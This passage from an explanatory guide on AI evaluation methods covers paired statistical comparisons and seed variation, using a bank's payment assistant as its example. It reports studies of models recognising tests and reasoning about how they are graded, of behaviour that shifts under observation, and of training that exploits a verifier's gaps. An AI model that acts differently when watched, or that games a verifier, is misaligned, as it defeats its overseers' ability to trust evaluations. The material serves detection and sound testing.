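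Paraphrases of one question create the same problem, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions. It cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, reports that correctly clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

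### Compare the models task by task

When two models attempt the same tasks, the developer can compare them task by task instead of comparing only their averages. Suppose an old model breaks the rule in 20 of 100 independent tasks and a new one in 12. If the developer treats the two sets of results as separate samples, the difference is 8 percentage points with a standard error of about 5, so it could easily be due to chance.

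Suppose both models fail on the same 11 tasks, the old model alone fails on 9 others, and the new model alone fails on 1 more. The 11 shared failures don't indicate which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 10 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

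*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting such paired differences and gives formulas that also account for clustering. Averaging several answers from each model to the same question reduces the noise further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining pairing and averaging lets controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller. A developer can check the procedure by testing the same model twice and comparing the results. If the analysis regularly finds a significant difference in such checks, it contains an error.

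### One training run tests only one model

Testing a trained model on more tasks gives a more precise result for that model but doesn't show whether the training method would work again. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which developers control with a number called a seed. In the spacecraft experiments by Hamilton and colleagues, agents that differed only in their seed could end up dependent on the filter or not.

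Yu trained the main version with three seeds, which gave violation rates of 9.2%, 10.7% and 11.0%. From these runs, we calculate a 95% interval of about 8% to 13% for the method's average violation rate, without counting the uncertainty from having only 23 tasks. All three runs used the same recorded trajectories and preference pairs, so collecting new trajectories each time might have produced more variation.

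If the bank wants to deploy one particular model, it can test that model thoroughly and needn't train others. To claim that its training method teaches the rule, it should repeat the training with several random seeds and report every result.

### Does the model recognise the test?

A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. The bank would then see a lower violation rate in the sandbox than with real customers. The sandbox rate can also be too high, because a model that recognises a simulation may break a rule because it assumes nobody will be harmed.

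Many models can tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript, and the researchers combined the answers into a score. They rated each model on how well its scores ranked evaluations above real conversations, with a rating of 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. The ratings ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

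The difference between tests and real use can be much easier for a model to spot in a developer's own test suite. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations from several sources. It labelled as evaluations at least 98.9% of the conversations from each type of traditional test, but only 5.38% of those from ordinary ChatGPT use. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

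A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about this during the test, so Williams and colleagues also examined the model's written reasoning. Some of the tests came from a 2025 study in which Apollo Research and OpenAI stress-tested deliberative alignment as a way to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals. In these tests and a group of tests for cheating on tasks, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group, compared with 0.018% in ordinary use. It reasoned about how it would be graded or overseen in 62% to 76% of the test samples, compared with 0.12% in ordinary use. A monitor also judged that such thoughts had affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulations of ordinary use.

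If a model doesn't mention being tested, that doesn't prove it is unaware of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about its own results, which compare how often a model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real use.

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, measured whether cues about testing change behaviour. They gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. This fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, as we would expect if models behave better under observation. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real. Only 21 of the 140 differences for individual models were statistically significant. A developer who hides a test by telling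 the model it is real may therefore change the model's behaviour, and can't assume that test awareness changes every model in the same direction.

It is better to make the test resemble real use. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with identifying details removed, delete everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response. In these simulations, GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Agents are harder to test this way because their tools depend on files and accounts that keep changing. The researchers used another language model to simulate the tools, giving it access to the original conversation, the code and records of earlier tool calls. A model trying to tell the real continuation from the simulated one then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the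 same as guessing.

The bank could use past conversations in the same way, with simulated accounts and instructions planted in some of the letters. This test could still undercount or miss some failures. In OpenAI's study, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the actual figure was 35.2, probably because the simulated environment didn't match the real one. A problem that occurs once in 10 million conversations will usually be absent from a sample of 1 million.

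### A completed results table

Suppose the bank writes 300 pairs of new tasks, each based on a different customer request. In one task of each pair, only the letter names the recipient, and in the other, the customer does. The bank runs each task once in every cell. These are invented results for one trained assistant:

| | Base model, gate off | Base model, gate on | Trained model, gate off | Trained model, gate on |
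|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden payments, counted by the training verifier | 40% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Forbidden payments, counted from the accounts | 42% | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Forbidden payments with new attack wording, counted from the accounts | 41% | 2% | 11% | 5% |
| Permitted payments completed | 70% | 66% | 68% | 67% |
| Tasks in which the gate intervened | – | 41% | – | 3% |

With the gate off, training reduced forbidden payments from 42% to 8% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 12%). The assistant still made almost as many permitted payments, so avoiding payments in general can't explain the drop. The new wording raised the violation rate only slightly. If two more training runs gave violation rates of 7% and 9%, the bank could conclude that its method teaches the assistant much of the rule.

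The bank should still keep the gate. An 8% violation rate is too high for payments, and it could be higher in real use if the assistant recognised most of the tasks as tests.

With the gate on, the trained assistant made forbidden payments in 15 of the 300 tasks, compared with 6 for the base model. In 12 tasks only the trained assistant failed, and in 3 only the base model did. If the two were equally reliable behind the gate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. Training therefore seems to have taught the assistant some payments that the verifier wrongly approves. The verifier counted no forbidden payments for either model with the gate on, and the retained share is about 92% by either count, so neither figure reveals the problem. The bank should correct the verifier, retrain the assistant from the base model and repeat the test on new tasks.
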